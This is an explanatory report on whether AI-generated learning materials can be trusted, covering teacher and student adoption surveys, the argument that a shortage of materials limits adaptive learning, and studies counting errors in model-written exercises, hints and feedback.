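# Can AI-Generated Learning Materials Be Trusted? Shortage, Quality and Educator Oversight

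## What are AI-generated learning materials, and what would it mean to trust them?

AI-generated learning materials are explanations, exercises, hints, quizzes, slides, lesson plans and any other materials for learning or teaching whose text or images came from an AI model. Material still counts as AI-generated if a teacher later rewrites half of it. Most are familiar kinds of material. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports what teachers in England told the survey app Teacher Tapp in November and December 2025. Among those who had used AI for schoolwork, 54% had used it to plan lessons, 50% to create quizzes and 45% to create test materials. Teachers also described using it to rewrite texts for lower reading ages and draft versions for pupils new to English. Individualised materials like these, selected or written to suit one learner, are the kind ordinary publishing supplies least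 well.

AI-generated learning materials also include pictures and video. *Promises and challenges of generative artificial intelligence for human learning* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2024) describes teachers using AI to turn written content into illustrations. It also cites a preliminary study in which students learned about as much from videos with synthetic instructors as from recordings of real ones.

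### How a model writes an exercise

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a fractions problem for ten-year-olds. Her request, called the prompt, goes to a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. After about a hundred rounds, the text includes a problem about pizza and its answer. Developers also train the model on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a request with an exercise instead of continuing the request. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and some can run a calculation or search the web along the way.

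The basic loop does not check the finished sentence against a textbook, so a false statement comes out as fluently as a true one. In 2024, Yan and colleagues traced these "hallucinations" to mismatches in the training data and to the complexity of some language tasks, and noted that ChatGPT often failed at logic and calculation that people find easy. The models of 2026 are far stronger at arithmetic. Another weakness, which has less to do with the model's ability, is missing information about the class. The teacher's prompt did not include which textbook the class uses, what it covered last week, or the girl who started learning English in September. The model fills such gaps with whatever is usual in its training text, which may not be what this class needs.

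Grounding is the common remedy. Someone chooses vetted sources, such as the official textbook, and software splits them into passages and indexes them. For each request, the software finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, with an instruction to write from them. *TeachMateGPT* (2026) describes a system that writes science questions using only Bangladesh's authorised Class 8 textbook, deliberately excluding commercial question banks and other people's notes. The teacher sees each question next to its supporting evidence and a verification report. The system warns her about any problems it finds but doesn't change the text, and she accepts, edits or discards each question. Aila, the lesson-planning assistant of England's Oak National Academy, draws on Oak's own lessons in a similar way.

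Grounding changes the model's input, but the model still writes token by token, so it can misrepresent a passage or add a sentence that the passage does not support. Any mistake in the textbook also carries over into the generated material.

### Three routes to the student

The same pizza problem can reach a child in three ways, which differ in who reads it first.

A teacher may use AI to generate learning material, correct it and hand it out. She knows the class, and a mistake she misses reaches perhaps thirty children. A learning platform may instead generate thousands of items, have reviewers or software check them, and release those that pass. Each check benefits every student who later uses the item, but any mistake it misses reaches all of them too. A student may also ask a chatbot for practice exercises and get them immediately, without anyone checking them first.

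The direct route allows the closest tailoring but the least opportunity for review. *LectūraAgents* (2026) presents a system that writes a whole lecture for a single learner profile, which includes academic level, prior knowledge and goals. If nobody else will see that lecture, checking it in advance would require a separate expert review for every student. When Yan and colleagues wrote, it was an open research question how much expert validation generated materials need, and the answer probably differs by route.

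In practice the routes overlap. When a teacher prints a generated worksheet for her class without reading it, the students receive it by the direct route, even if the software's terms of use were written on the assumption that she would check it.

### How many teachers and students use AI

AI use among American teachers rose steeply and then levelled off. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues) cites a survey by the research organisation RAND in which nearly one in five teachers was using AI for teaching in autumn 2023. By spring 2025, 60% were using it, according to the polling firm Gallup, and just over half of those used it every week. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports a figure of 59% for school educators in 2025–26, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and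 What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) also reports a year of steady use. K-12 Dive cites a higher figure, 85% of teachers in 2024–25, from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Differently worded questions may account for much of the gap.

Making learning materials is only one of the ways teachers use AI at work. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 33% of teachers used AI at least monthly to make worksheets or activities, and 28% used it that often to modify materials for students' needs. K-12 Dive reports that in a Gallup survey from February and March 2026, just under half of teachers had received no guidance on creating class materials with AI.

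Teachers' use of AI varies widely between countries. The OECD's 2024 international teacher survey found that, on average, 36% of teachers had used AI in their work, but only 14% had in France. The share was around 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*. Wespieser found that only 12% of teachers in England had never used AI for schoolwork by late 2025.

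AI use is more widespread among students. RAND's *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) found that the share of American middle school, high school and college students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026). Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 70% of American 13- to 17-year-olds used AI for schoolwork in spring 2026. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 95% of British undergraduates used AI in some way, and 61% had asked it to explain concepts while preparing assessed work.

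An explanation that a student requests from a chatbot is an AI-generated learning material that no educator has seen. Getting material this way is already ordinary for teenagers who use AI for schoolwork. Common Sense Media found that 68% of them use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and 14% use purpose-built tutors.

### Five questions about one exercise

Here is an invented exercise for a class of ten-year-olds whose textbook has just reached adding fractions where one denominator is a multiple of the other: *Maya eats 1/4 of a pizza and Leo eats 3/8 of the same pizza. What fraction of the pizza have they eaten altogether?* A child should rewrite 1/4 as 2/8 and get 5/8. The exercise can go wrong in at least five largely independent ways.

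**Is it correct?** Suppose the answer key gives 4/12. That answer comes from adding the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. Children often make this mistake, and those who do would find their wrong answer in the key.

**Does it match the curriculum?** If the fractions were 5/12 and 7/18 and the key gave 29/36, the mathematics would be correct, but this class has not yet learned to find a common denominator that appears in neither fraction. Teachers seem to meet this failure often. One teacher interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) generated a twelve-question paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. Another warned that ChatGPT is "not an O-level teacher", because its explanations could go far deeper than the syllabus for that school examination required.

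**Does it teach well?** If the original problem offered four answers to choose from (1/8, 1/4, 3/8 and 5/8), a child could pick the right one without adding anything, because Leo alone ate 3/8 and only one option is larger. The question would be accurate and fit the chapter, but it would give no practice in adding fractions. According to *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors* (2026), earlier evaluations of AI responses in education focused on correct answers and text quality. The paper identifies other factors that matter for learning, including whether ideas come in a workable order, how the help builds up, and what level of thinking a task demands.

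**Does it suit the learner?** Suppose the pizza problem is set in a ninety-word story about a birthday party, and the reader is the girl who started English in September. She may be able to add the fractions but not find them in the text. For a blind pupil, the fault could be a picture of the pizza that shows the numbers but has no text description. A teacher looking at the screen would not notice the missing description, since accessibility depends partly on the page's underlying code. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026) tests for this using the international guidelines for accessible web content, and treats overload (too much text or too many visual elements) as a separate fault. The evaluation in *LectūraAgents* similarly scores the quality of a lecture separately from how well it fits the learner's profile.

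**Is it fair and safe?** Suppose the word problem says Maya eats 1/4 "because she is watching her weight" and Leo eats 3/8 "because he is a growing boy". The answer is still 5/8, but thirty ten-year-olds have also read a remark about girls and dieting. Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *EduZone*, list 28 kinds of risk for AI in schools, including bias by gender, class, religion and disability, self-harm content and the misuse of personal data. Their list also includes factual inaccuracy and excessive cognitive load, which here fall under correctness and fit to the learner.

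Each question takes different knowledge to answer. A mathematician who has never met the class can tell whether 5/8 is right. Checking whether the material matches the curriculum requires opening the textbook, and judging whether the wording suits the girl requires knowing her, or at least having good data about her. A reviewer or a piece of software that is reliable on one question may be unable to answer another.

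Students use some of these tests when they judge AI output for themselves. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) analysed students' chatbot conversations and written reflections and found that they applied eight criteria: accuracy, completeness, relevance to the task, personalisation, practicality, creativity, fairness and ethics. None of the eight concerns whether a response would help the student learn, which is hard for students to judge in a subject they do not yet know.

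### Trust, trustworthiness and the fair comparison

A teacher trusts a generated quiz to the extent that she gives it to her class without checking it, and a student trusts an explanation by acting on it. Trustworthiness is a property of the material itself, and depends on how well it would do on the five questions. So people can trust poor materials, or spend an hour checking good ones.

Adoption figures are at best rough evidence of trust, because they do not separate users who check AI output from those who don't. The teacher with the twelve-question paper kept using AI to write tests. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, he says that cross-checking against the textbook makes AI an asset instead of a risk. A survey would count him as a user, though he places little trust in any single question. A vice-principal in the same study restricted teachers' use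 of ChatGPT after an AI-assisted answer contradicted the prescribed book. Both are reasonable responses to seeing output that strayed from the textbook.

Teachers' trust also varies with the task. Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) reports a poll of 545 American teachers and quotes several. Michele Naber, who teaches biology, has had success using AI to generate multiple-choice questions, which cut an hour's work to five minutes. Joann Purcell, who teaches mathematics, finds AI too unreliable for writing questions; if she has to hunt for the mistakes, she says, "I might as well just write the question myself." Her objection is to the time spent checking, and it would hold even if most of the questions were fine. In England, 35% of the teachers who do not use AI gave much the same reason in Wespieser's survey, and 56% cited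 worries about reliability.

Students' trust in AI appears to be growing. Stephenson and Armstrong found that fear of false results puts significantly fewer British undergraduates off AI than it did a year earlier. Better models or habit could explain the change, but the survey data cannot show which. Common Sense Media reports that 25% of American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork say they sometimes use an answer as it is, and that only 26% of all teenagers recall a teacher ever discussing how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

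Whether materials deserve this reliance should be judged against what the student would otherwise have got, not against perfection, since textbooks contain errors and tired teachers write bad worksheets. That alternative depends on the route. For a teacher, it may be a worksheet from the internet or last year's photocopy, given to the whole class. Only about six in ten teachers in the OECD's survey say they frequently or always direct students to different materials according to need. For a teenager stuck on homework, the alternatives are mostly people. When Common Sense Media asked teenagers what they usually do first, 26% said they ask a teacher or parent, 25% work at the problem alone, 14% ask a friend and 10% go to an AI tool. Sometimes the student would otherwise have nothing, and the argument that AI can relieve a shortage of suitable materials is strongest in those cases.

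The comparison can also count against AI when a class already has a well-tested textbook, because a merely acceptable generated exercise is worse than what the textbook offers.

Few studies directly compare materials prepared with and without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, describes a randomised trial, which assigned teachers by chance either to have access to ChatGPT or to prepare lessons without AI. The teachers with ChatGPT spent less time preparing, and outside reviewers rated the two sets of materials as comparable in quality. This is the right comparison for materials that a teacher reads before the class does. The result does not carry over to a chatbot writing for a student with no teacher involved, and reviewers' ratings do not measure what students learned.

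## Is a shortage of suitable materials what holds AI in education back?

One explanation of why AI has not done more for individual learners is that it has had too little to give them. Chiu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic literature review on opportunities, challenges, and future research recommendations*, surveyed research on AI in learning, teaching, assessment and administration, and named the lack of relevant resources for personalised learning as a key challenge. Denny, Khosravi and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust AI-Generated Educational Content?*, repeated the point and suggested that language models might help. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

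1. Adaptive teaching requires a large stock of varied items, because software can only give a learner the right exercise if that exercise exists.
2. People write such items slowly and at high cost.
3. Adaptive systems therefore have too little to choose from, and treat learners more alike than their designers intended.
4. So a machine that writes items cheaply would remove the main obstacle.

The last step does not follow from the others, because suitable materials can be scarce without being the main obstacle. A review's list of challenges records what researchers worry about but doesn't measure how much each worry matters, and other reviewers have raised different concerns. *Appendix L* counts the benefits and challenges named in 31 general reviews of AI in education. Personalised learning is the top benefit, with 12 mentions, and a lack of ethical consideration is the top challenge.

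### Why adapting takes so many items

Adaptive software works on two levels, which the researcher Kurt VanLehn called loops. In the inner loop, the software helps a student through one problem, with feedback on each step and a hint on request. In the outer loop, it picks the next problem. Suppose a boy gets 1/4 + 3/8 wrong. He needs another problem on the same skill, perhaps an easier one, with different numbers so that he can't reuse the answer he has just seen. If the software has only two problems on that skill, it will have to repeat one on his third attempt, however well it has diagnosed his mistake.

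Each way of adapting a course to its students multiplies the number of items it needs. A hypothetical mathematics course that covers 300 skills at 3 levels of difficulty, with 10 items for each skill at each level, needs 300 × 3 × 10 = 9,000 items. Offering it in 4 languages raises the total to 36,000, and a second version of every item for weaker readers would double that to 72,000. A child who works in one language and at one level would draw on only 3,000 of the 36,000. A publisher who prints one textbook for everybody avoids this multiplication.

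If an author needs twenty minutes to write an item with its answer and a hint, the first 9,000 items take 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, not counting translation.

Authors can save work with templates, though, a method much older than language models. Ten fractions problems at the same level can differ only in their numbers, so an author can write one template and fill it in ten times from a spreadsheet. The 9,000 items then require only 900 templates. Templates weaken the argument more for arithmetic than for reading or history, where ten comprehension exercises need ten different passages.

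### What an hour of tutoring software cost to build

The best-known figures on development time come from intelligent tutoring systems, programs that guide a student through a problem step by step. In *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2009) collected earlier estimates of the development hours behind each hour of instruction and compared them with projects that had used the team's own authoring tool.

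| Software | Development hours per hour of instruction |
|---|---|
| Earlier estimates in the literature (1987 and 2003) | 200 to 300 |
| Algebra and Geometry Cognitive Tutors, built before the tool | about 200 |
| Whole-number division, built with the tool | 107 |
| Algebra, built with the tool | 87 |
| Stoichiometry (quantities in chemical reactions), built with the tool | 85 |
| Fractions, built with the tool | 48 |

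The older systems were expensive largely because programmers had to write rules that let the software solve each problem as a competent student would. With the new tool, an author lays out the screen by dragging and dropping, then solves the problem on it in the ways a student might. The software records the steps as a map of acceptable solutions, which the author edits and annotates. Cheaper staff can do this work because it takes no programming. Aleven and colleagues estimate that the tool cuts the total cost by a factor of four to eight.

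They also call all of these estimates rough. Project leaders often worked out their hours afterwards, and the older teams may have produced better software through more rounds of revision. Projects that made an hour of instruction or less did no better than the historical figures, probably because much of the time went into learning the tool.

Even at the lowest ratio, developing a whole course takes a lot of work. A blog post, *Tools for Building Tutors, and Tutors for Computing Education*, estimates that a one-semester college course contains 195 hours of learning activity. At 48 to 1, the course would take 9,360 hours to develop, or about five years of one person's full-time work. At 300 to 1, it would take 58,500 hours.

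These ratios support the claim that good adaptive materials were expensive, but they are weaker evidence of what it cost to write individual items, because the hours also include analysing the task, designing the screen, testing and debugging. According to Aleven and colleagues, most of the work went into creating each new type of problem, and adding another problem of the same type was fairly easy, even in the older systems. A language model that writes the text of ten more fractions problems therefore saves work that was already fairly easy. Current models can also write software, so they may reduce the work of creating a new problem type, though figures from 2009 cannot show by how much.

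### Asking students to write the stock

Before language models, some university teachers addressed the shortage of authors through learnersourcing, in which students write and review learning materials for one another, usually as part of their coursework. In PeerWise, one of the most widely cited systems, a student writes a multiple-choice question and marks the correct answer, and classmates then answer and review it. Other systems collect programming exercises, database exercises or hints in a similar way.

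RiPPLE, a more recent platform, joins learnersourcing to adaptive practice. Denny and colleagues describe three activities:

- **Create.** A student writes an item, tags it with topics from the course and says how difficult it is.
- **Evaluate.** Several classmates rate the item against set criteria, say how confident they are and write comments. The software combines their reviews into a decision. Good items enter a shared collection, and weak ones go back to the author with the comments. The software also picks out items for the teacher to spot-check.
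- **Practise.** The software recommends items from the collection according to what each student needs to work on.

Denny and colleagues ran their study in a first-year programming course with 950 students. If each student wrote one item in a week, the course would gain 950 items. Studies of PeerWise have also found that students learn measurably from writing the questions, a benefit they lose if a model writes them.

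Denny and colleagues list two well-documented problems with student-written resources. Many are inaccurate or otherwise poor, and students need a reason to write them. In the Auckland course, finishing the lab session that included the writing task earned students 2% of their grade. Other teachers have tried points, badges and leaderboards. Peer review catches some of the bad items. Research on RiPPLE found that students' ratings correlated strongly with experts' ratings, although some students judged better than others.

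Coverage is harder to fix. If each student wrote one item, filling the 36,000-item course would take 38 years of Auckland intakes. Students who chose their own topics would also tend to write about the same popular ones, so a rarely taught skill at the hardest level might still have no items. Learnersourcing also requires students who already write well and know something of the subject, so ten-year-olds who are only starting to read cannot build a reading course for one another.

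By 2023 a language model could take over writing the examples. Students in Denny and colleagues' course rated the model's examples about as highly as their classmates', without knowing which came from the model.

### Where the shortage is plainest

Some learners don't have enough textbooks. World Education Blog (2022), written by UNESCO's education monitoring team, reports that Africa has one textbook for every three children, and that having a book of their own can raise children's literacy scores by up to 20%. Only 31% of African countries report one textbook per student, according to DataFirst's *A New Era for Foundational Learning Data in Africa*. Before 2017, Cameroon had one textbook for every 12 students, and one for up to 30 in disadvantaged areas, according to the World Bank (2024). A Cameroonian primary teacher interviewed for the Global Partnership for Education's *Cameroon* remembers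 having a few books for a class of 120. After the government's reforms, every two of his pupils share a book, and he finds them more attentive.

Making materials cheaper to write would not have helped that class much, because Cameroon's main shortage was of copies. The government eased it by changing how it chose and bought books. Text from a chatbot would still have to be printed or read on a screen, and a school that cannot get textbooks is unlikely to have a screen for each child.

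For children who speak a minority language, learning materials in that language may not exist. World Education Blog reports that only one in five African children is taught in the language they speak at home, and UN News (2022) reports that the share is at most a third in 16 of 22 countries. Mozambique has expanded bilingual teaching to about a quarter of its primary schools, and children in those schools achieve results 15% higher than children taught in one language. Books are only one part of bilingual teaching, but the comparison still suggests that materials in a child's own language are worth having. A ministry that could never afford to commission them in a dozen languages might be able to afford to generate them with AI.

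But a model learns a language from text, and languages with few textbooks usually have little other text. Generated materials are therefore likely to be worst in some of the languages where they are most needed.

Figures on disabled learners are less precise. For *The Supplemental Curriculum Bazaar*, Polikoff and Dean (2019) had experts rate 328 of the most downloaded high school English materials on three American websites. The experts rated 86% of the materials as giving teachers no support for adapting them to different learners, and fewer than 1% as giving extensive support. These learners include students with disabilities, students still learning English, and high and low achievers, so the figures don't show how many of the materials a blind student could use.

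The text of a lesson often already exists, but a blind student needs it converted into braille or speech, with the pictures described and the equations made readable. *An AI-based Learning Companion Promoting Lifelong Learning Opportunities for All* (Pérez-Ortiz, Novak and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype for blind and visually impaired learners that combines existing assistive technology with software that recommends lessons from open collections rather than writing new ones.

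### Millions of lessons, many of them weak

Most school subjects taught in English do not seem to lack materials. Oak National Academy had published 10,941 free lessons by December 2025, according to *Five key insights from our 24/25 Impact Report* (Budai, 2025), and 196,143 teachers used its resources between January and July of that year. Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace where teachers sell materials to one another, already reported more than 3 million resources in 2019.

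Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion to Chiu and colleagues. In 2020, they observed that open educational resources, which are free for anyone to use, were multiplying very fast and that learners could feel overwhelmed by the choice. The obstacles they saw were uneven quality, an imbalance between languages, and isolated collections, where a search of one misses materials in the others. They proposed using AI to find, translate and recommend existing materials. If they were right, adding millions of AI-generated worksheets would make the problem worse.

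Both diagnoses can be true, because adaptive software needs many exercises on each topic, and a large collection of lessons can still lack them. Oak's lessons cover every subject and age group in England's national curriculum, so any one topic gets only a few. A teacher may find an excellent lesson on adding fractions there, but not thirty graded exercises for a pupil who keeps adding the denominators.

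Quality is the other difficulty. The experts in Polikoff and Dean's study judged that 64% of the human-written materials were not worth using or probably not worth using. The weaknesses were in the teaching: only about half of the materials included a scoring guide, nearly half of the main activities required no strategic or extended reasoning, and most of the multi-day units did little to build knowledge from one lesson to the next. Factual errors were seldom the reason for the low ratings, since 77% of the materials had no errors or very few, and only 2% had moderate or major ones. The texts assigned to students were also mostly good.

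Popularity did not help teachers find the better lessons. On Teachers Pay Teachers, the materials in the study had an average user rating of 3.98 out of 4, but experts gave them an average of 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 3. *The quest for quality within an online educational marketplace* reports a similar mismatch in another subject. Three experts scored the site's 100 best-selling activities for eleventh-grade American history, and their scores did not correlate with users' ratings or the number of ratings.

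Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objected that the problem may lie with what the experts think teachers should use. His objection has some merit, because the teachers whom Dean interviewed wanted materials that would fill a gap, interest their students or save time, and they rarely used anything unchanged. A worksheet that scores badly as a finished lesson can still be useful to cut up and rearrange. In the study's foreword, Amber Northern and Michael Petrilli concede that some of the criteria may have been too strict for a single supplementary item, such as the expectation that it include several authors from diverse groups. They also warn against applying the results to other materials, and the study covers only one subject in high schools. The objection applies less to the missing scoring guides and undemanding tasks, because busy teachers have to write the guides and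 improve the tasks in their own time.

Reviewing materials before publication seems to help, but perhaps not very much. Edutopia, a website for teachers, says that demanding mathematics tasks are notably easier to find on sites that review materials first than on sites where anyone can post. In Polikoff and Dean's study, ReadWriteThink, which has every lesson peer-reviewed, did best. Even there, the experts put 55% of the materials in the two lowest categories, compared with 72% on Teachers Pay Teachers.

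Many teachers lack good lessons that are quick to find and fit their class. The behaviour of Oak's users also suggests this. By September 2025, 42,610 people had downloaded 191,765 resources they had made with Aila, Oak's AI lesson assistant, although Oak offered thousands of finished lessons for free. Some were no doubt trying out a new tool, but others presumably wanted something the finished lessons lacked. Budai reports that most teachers interviewed about Oak's ready-made resources adapt them to their own students.

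### Students, teachers and devices

Good materials don't help students who don't use them. Denny and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by MacNeil and colleagues, who placed free AI-written explanations beside the matching code in an online course textbook. Students who read the explanations found them useful, but fewer engaged with them than the researchers had expected. The experiment had only about 50 participants, so the evidence is slight, and better explanations might have drawn more readers. Still, it shows that supply can exceed demand even when a material is well matched to the task.

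Teachers' time is a separate limit. Budai reports that people who used Oak's resources estimated they saved four hours a week on average, but that planning still took them considerable time. Individualised materials can add to the work. If each of thirty children has a different worksheet, the teacher has thirty different sets of answers to mark and can't go through one shared problem at the board. Software can do the marking, but only if the children work on screens.

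Tanzanian schools face all of these limits. In *Generative AI as a partner for teachers in building personalised learning paths*, Kamaghe (2026) had 120 secondary school teachers there try ChatGPT and Grok for planning lessons, setting assessments and adapting content. Classes in Tanzania average 40 to 60 students, and materials are scarce. The teachers rated adaptability to individual needs at 4.5 with AI, up from 2.5 with traditional methods. But Kamaghe chose them partly for their willingness to adopt AI, and 70% worked in urban schools, so they probably rated the tools more favourably than typical teachers would. Inadequate training and infrastructure remained significant obstacles, especially in rural areas.

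A rural teacher with one phone could still use AI to generate a good exercise in Kiswahili and copy it onto the blackboard for fifty students, which would relieve a real shortage. But she could not give each student a different exercise, so the potential benefits of AI that depend on individualised materials would still require more devices.

These obstacles are hard to separate by observation alone, because dull or badly pitched exercises can make students lose interest. A randomised trial could separate them by giving every class the same adaptive software, but giving half of the classes ten times as many items of similar quality. If the extra items made little difference to learning, the shortage of materials would look like a minor obstacle.

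### From writing to checking

In The Hechinger Report's *Most English lessons on Teachers Pay Teachers and other sites are mediocre*, Polikoff said it would take "a lot of work to identify what's good" among lessons that people had written one at a time. A language model removes the delay that used to limit how fast the number of lessons could grow, but it doesn't add people who can tell a good lesson from a bad one. For the invented course, software could produce all 36,000 items in a few days at most, while a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need 1,200 hours.

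Reviewers are also likely to be scarcest where materials are. A ministry that cannot find people to write a science course in a minority language will have trouble finding people to check one, since checking requires much the same knowledge of the subject, the language and the children. In learnersourcing, by contrast, every student who wrote an item also reviewed other people's, so the process produced reviewers along with materials. Whether AI generation ends the shortage or moves it from writing to checking depends on how many of the 36,000 items are faulty and how many someone has to read to find out.

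## How often are generated materials wrong, and do the errors harm learning?

The share of faulty items in a generated course depends on the model, the type of material and how strictly someone checks it. Studies of models from 2022 and 2023 often found mistakes in a quarter or more of the items. The best models of 2026 write mathematics problems that are almost always solvable, but some of their multiple-choice questions still need correction. Weaker models are also in use and make many more mistakes.

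### The first counts

Programming teachers were among the first to count errors. In *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations using Large Language Models*, Sarsa, Denny and colleagues (2022) had Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, explain four short programs line by line, five times each. Of the 20 explanations, 90% covered every part of the program, but only 117 of the 174 line explanations (67%) were correct. Codex often explained "speed > 100" as "if speed is less than 100". The researchers marked strictly, rejecting even lines that only left out an "otherwise" that the program's logic required.

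The errors clustered by program. For two of the programs, every explanation got comparisons or conditions wrong, while all five explanations of a currency converter were entirely correct. A teacher who had tried Codex only on the converter would have thought it reliable.

Codex also wrote 240 programming exercises. The researchers read half of them and found that 75% described a sensible problem. Codex supplied both a sample solution and automatic tests, which a learning platform would use to mark students' programs, for 165 of the exercises. The solution passed the tests in only 51 of these. The failures usually happened because the solution printed its answer on the screen when the tests needed the program to return it as a value. Some tests were themselves wrong. In one, the correct answer for the even numbers among 1, 2 and 3 was given as 2 and 4, so a student who solved the exercise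 correctly would have failed it.

In the Auckland programming course, Denny and colleagues mixed 100 of Codex's code examples, each with an explanation, into the 886 that students had written. The students' blind reviews produced these average ratings out of 5:

| | Students' examples | Codex's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code is correct | 4.09 | 4.03 |
| Explanation is correct | 4.01 | 4.10 |
| Example is helpful | 3.91 | 3.89 |
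| Overall quality | 3.94 | 3.85 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. But the ratings don't measure how many examples were correct. The raters were beginners judging code on topics they were still learning, and the study had no expert marking to check their ratings against. Classmates' work is also a weak standard of comparison, because student-written resources are often inaccurate. If a fifth of the examples in each set had contained a subtle mistake, the ratings might have been just as close.

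One of the two Codex examples printed in the paper contains such a mistake. The program is meant to remove every occurrence of a chosen letter from a word. When it finds the letter, it shifts the rest of the word one place to the left and then moves on to the next position, so it skips the letter that just moved into the gap. Removing "a" from "banana" works and leaves "bnn", but removing "l" from "hello" leaves "helo". The explanation describes the steps clearly but wrongly states that the code removes all occurrences, and a student who tried only "banana" would have had no reason to doubt it.

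### ChatGPT's mathematics hints

Errors are easier to count in mathematics, where most answers are either right or wrong. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write worked solutions to 75 textbook problems. Six undergraduates who worked on tutoring materials checked the answers and steps, and they almost always agreed with one another. On average, they rejected 24 of the solutions, or 32%. Every rejected solution had both a wrong answer and wrong steps, but none had poor spelling or grammar that might have made a reader suspicious.

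Pardos and Bhandari also tried a remedy called self-consistency, which relies on repeated sampling:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, in separate conversations.
2. Group the ten solutions by their final answer.
3. Keep the answer with the largest group, and choose at random if there is a tie.

| Subject | Wrong with one attempt | Wrong with the commonest of ten answers |
|---|---|---|
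| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

The method works when the correct attempts agree and the wrong ones differ from one another. If five of ten attempts give x = 4 and the other five give five different answers, x = 4 gets the most votes even though the model was wrong half the time. But if the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the mistake gets the most votes. That may be why results improved less in statistics, where the problems were about independent and mutually exclusive events. A model that confuses the two ideas is likely to do so every time. The method also needs short answers that are easy to compare, so it would be harder to apply to an explanation of why the First World War began.

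Pardos and Bhandari tested whether the hints helped people learn. They recruited adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and 274 completed the study. Each took a three-question test, practised on five problems and then retook the test. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise with ChatGPT's solutions, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Average scores rose by 17.0 percentage points with ChatGPT's solutions, 11.6 with the human hints and 1.9 with no hints.

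ChatGPT's solutions were clearly better than no hints. The difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show they were "equivalent", as the paper's title says. With groups of 98 and 86 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. The ChatGPT group also had more room to improve, since it averaged 44% on the first test, compared with 53% for the group with human hints. This was partly because more of its members were assigned college algebra, the hardest subject.

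An earlier pilot with 77 participants by the same researchers, *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (2023), had instead found that participants given human hints improved significantly more than those given ChatGPT hints. But in intermediate algebra, the ChatGPT group had scored 80% before practising, against 51% for the human-hint group, so it had little room to improve.

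In both experiments, learners saw only the ChatGPT solutions that had passed a check, not the third that were faulty. The gains were therefore measured only for checked materials. Checking was quick, at about 38 seconds a hint, but the checker had to be able to do the algebra.

### What better models have fixed in mathematics

Current models almost always write school exercises that make mathematical sense. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares generated mathematics problems with human-written ones. The share judged solvable was 99.9% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for Gemini-3.5-Flash, against 98.3% for the human-written problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, the share was 92.6%.

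These figures need some caution because a solvable problem can still have a wrong answer key. The judges were also language models, which may miss the kinds of mistakes that language models make. They rated all of the essay feedback from GPT-5.2 and Gemini as accurate, but only 88.6% of the human-written feedback. Some of that gap may come from a bias toward model-written prose.

The same comparison also tested two prompting methods intended to make models' output more varied. GPT-5.2 and Gemini stayed accurate, but with one of the methods, the share of accurate essay feedback from Qwen-3.6-27B, a smaller model, fell from 88.3% to 75.2%. A teacher who asks a weaker model for more varied output may therefore get more mistakes.

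A math problem can have a correct answer and still be unrealistic, such as one about a girl who trains for a 5 km race by running 90 km every morning. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems* (2026) tested word problems that a model had rewritten around students' interests. The most common weaknesses in the first drafts were unrealistic quantities or situations, and contexts that did not seem authentic for the age group.

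Models still differ widely in how accurately they solve harder mathematics. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems in statics, the branch of mechanics that deals with forces on structures at rest. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 64.5%. Even recent models varied, with those released in July 2026 solving between 64.5% and 95.5%. The benchmark tests solving problems rather than writing them, but a model that cannot solve a problem is unlikely to write a sound worked solution to it. Teachers and students often don't know which model their school's software uses, so they may not know how error-prone it is.

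### Feedback on students' answers

AI feedback on a student's work can be wrong about the student's reasoning as well as about the problem. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes a mock statistics exam in which 70 students received AI feedback on 38 tasks. Although the instructors had given the model the correct answers, 167 of the 2,389 pieces of feedback (7%) contained errors, and only 13 of the tasks had no errors in their feedback. The researchers counted anything that might confuse, distract or mislead a student as an error, and they thought students would easily recognise some of these errors.

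*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports an error rate about fifty times lower. In a trial in British classrooms, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted chat messages to pupils who had got a maths question wrong, and human tutors supervised what it sent. Of its 3,617 drafts, 5 (0.1%) had factual errors.

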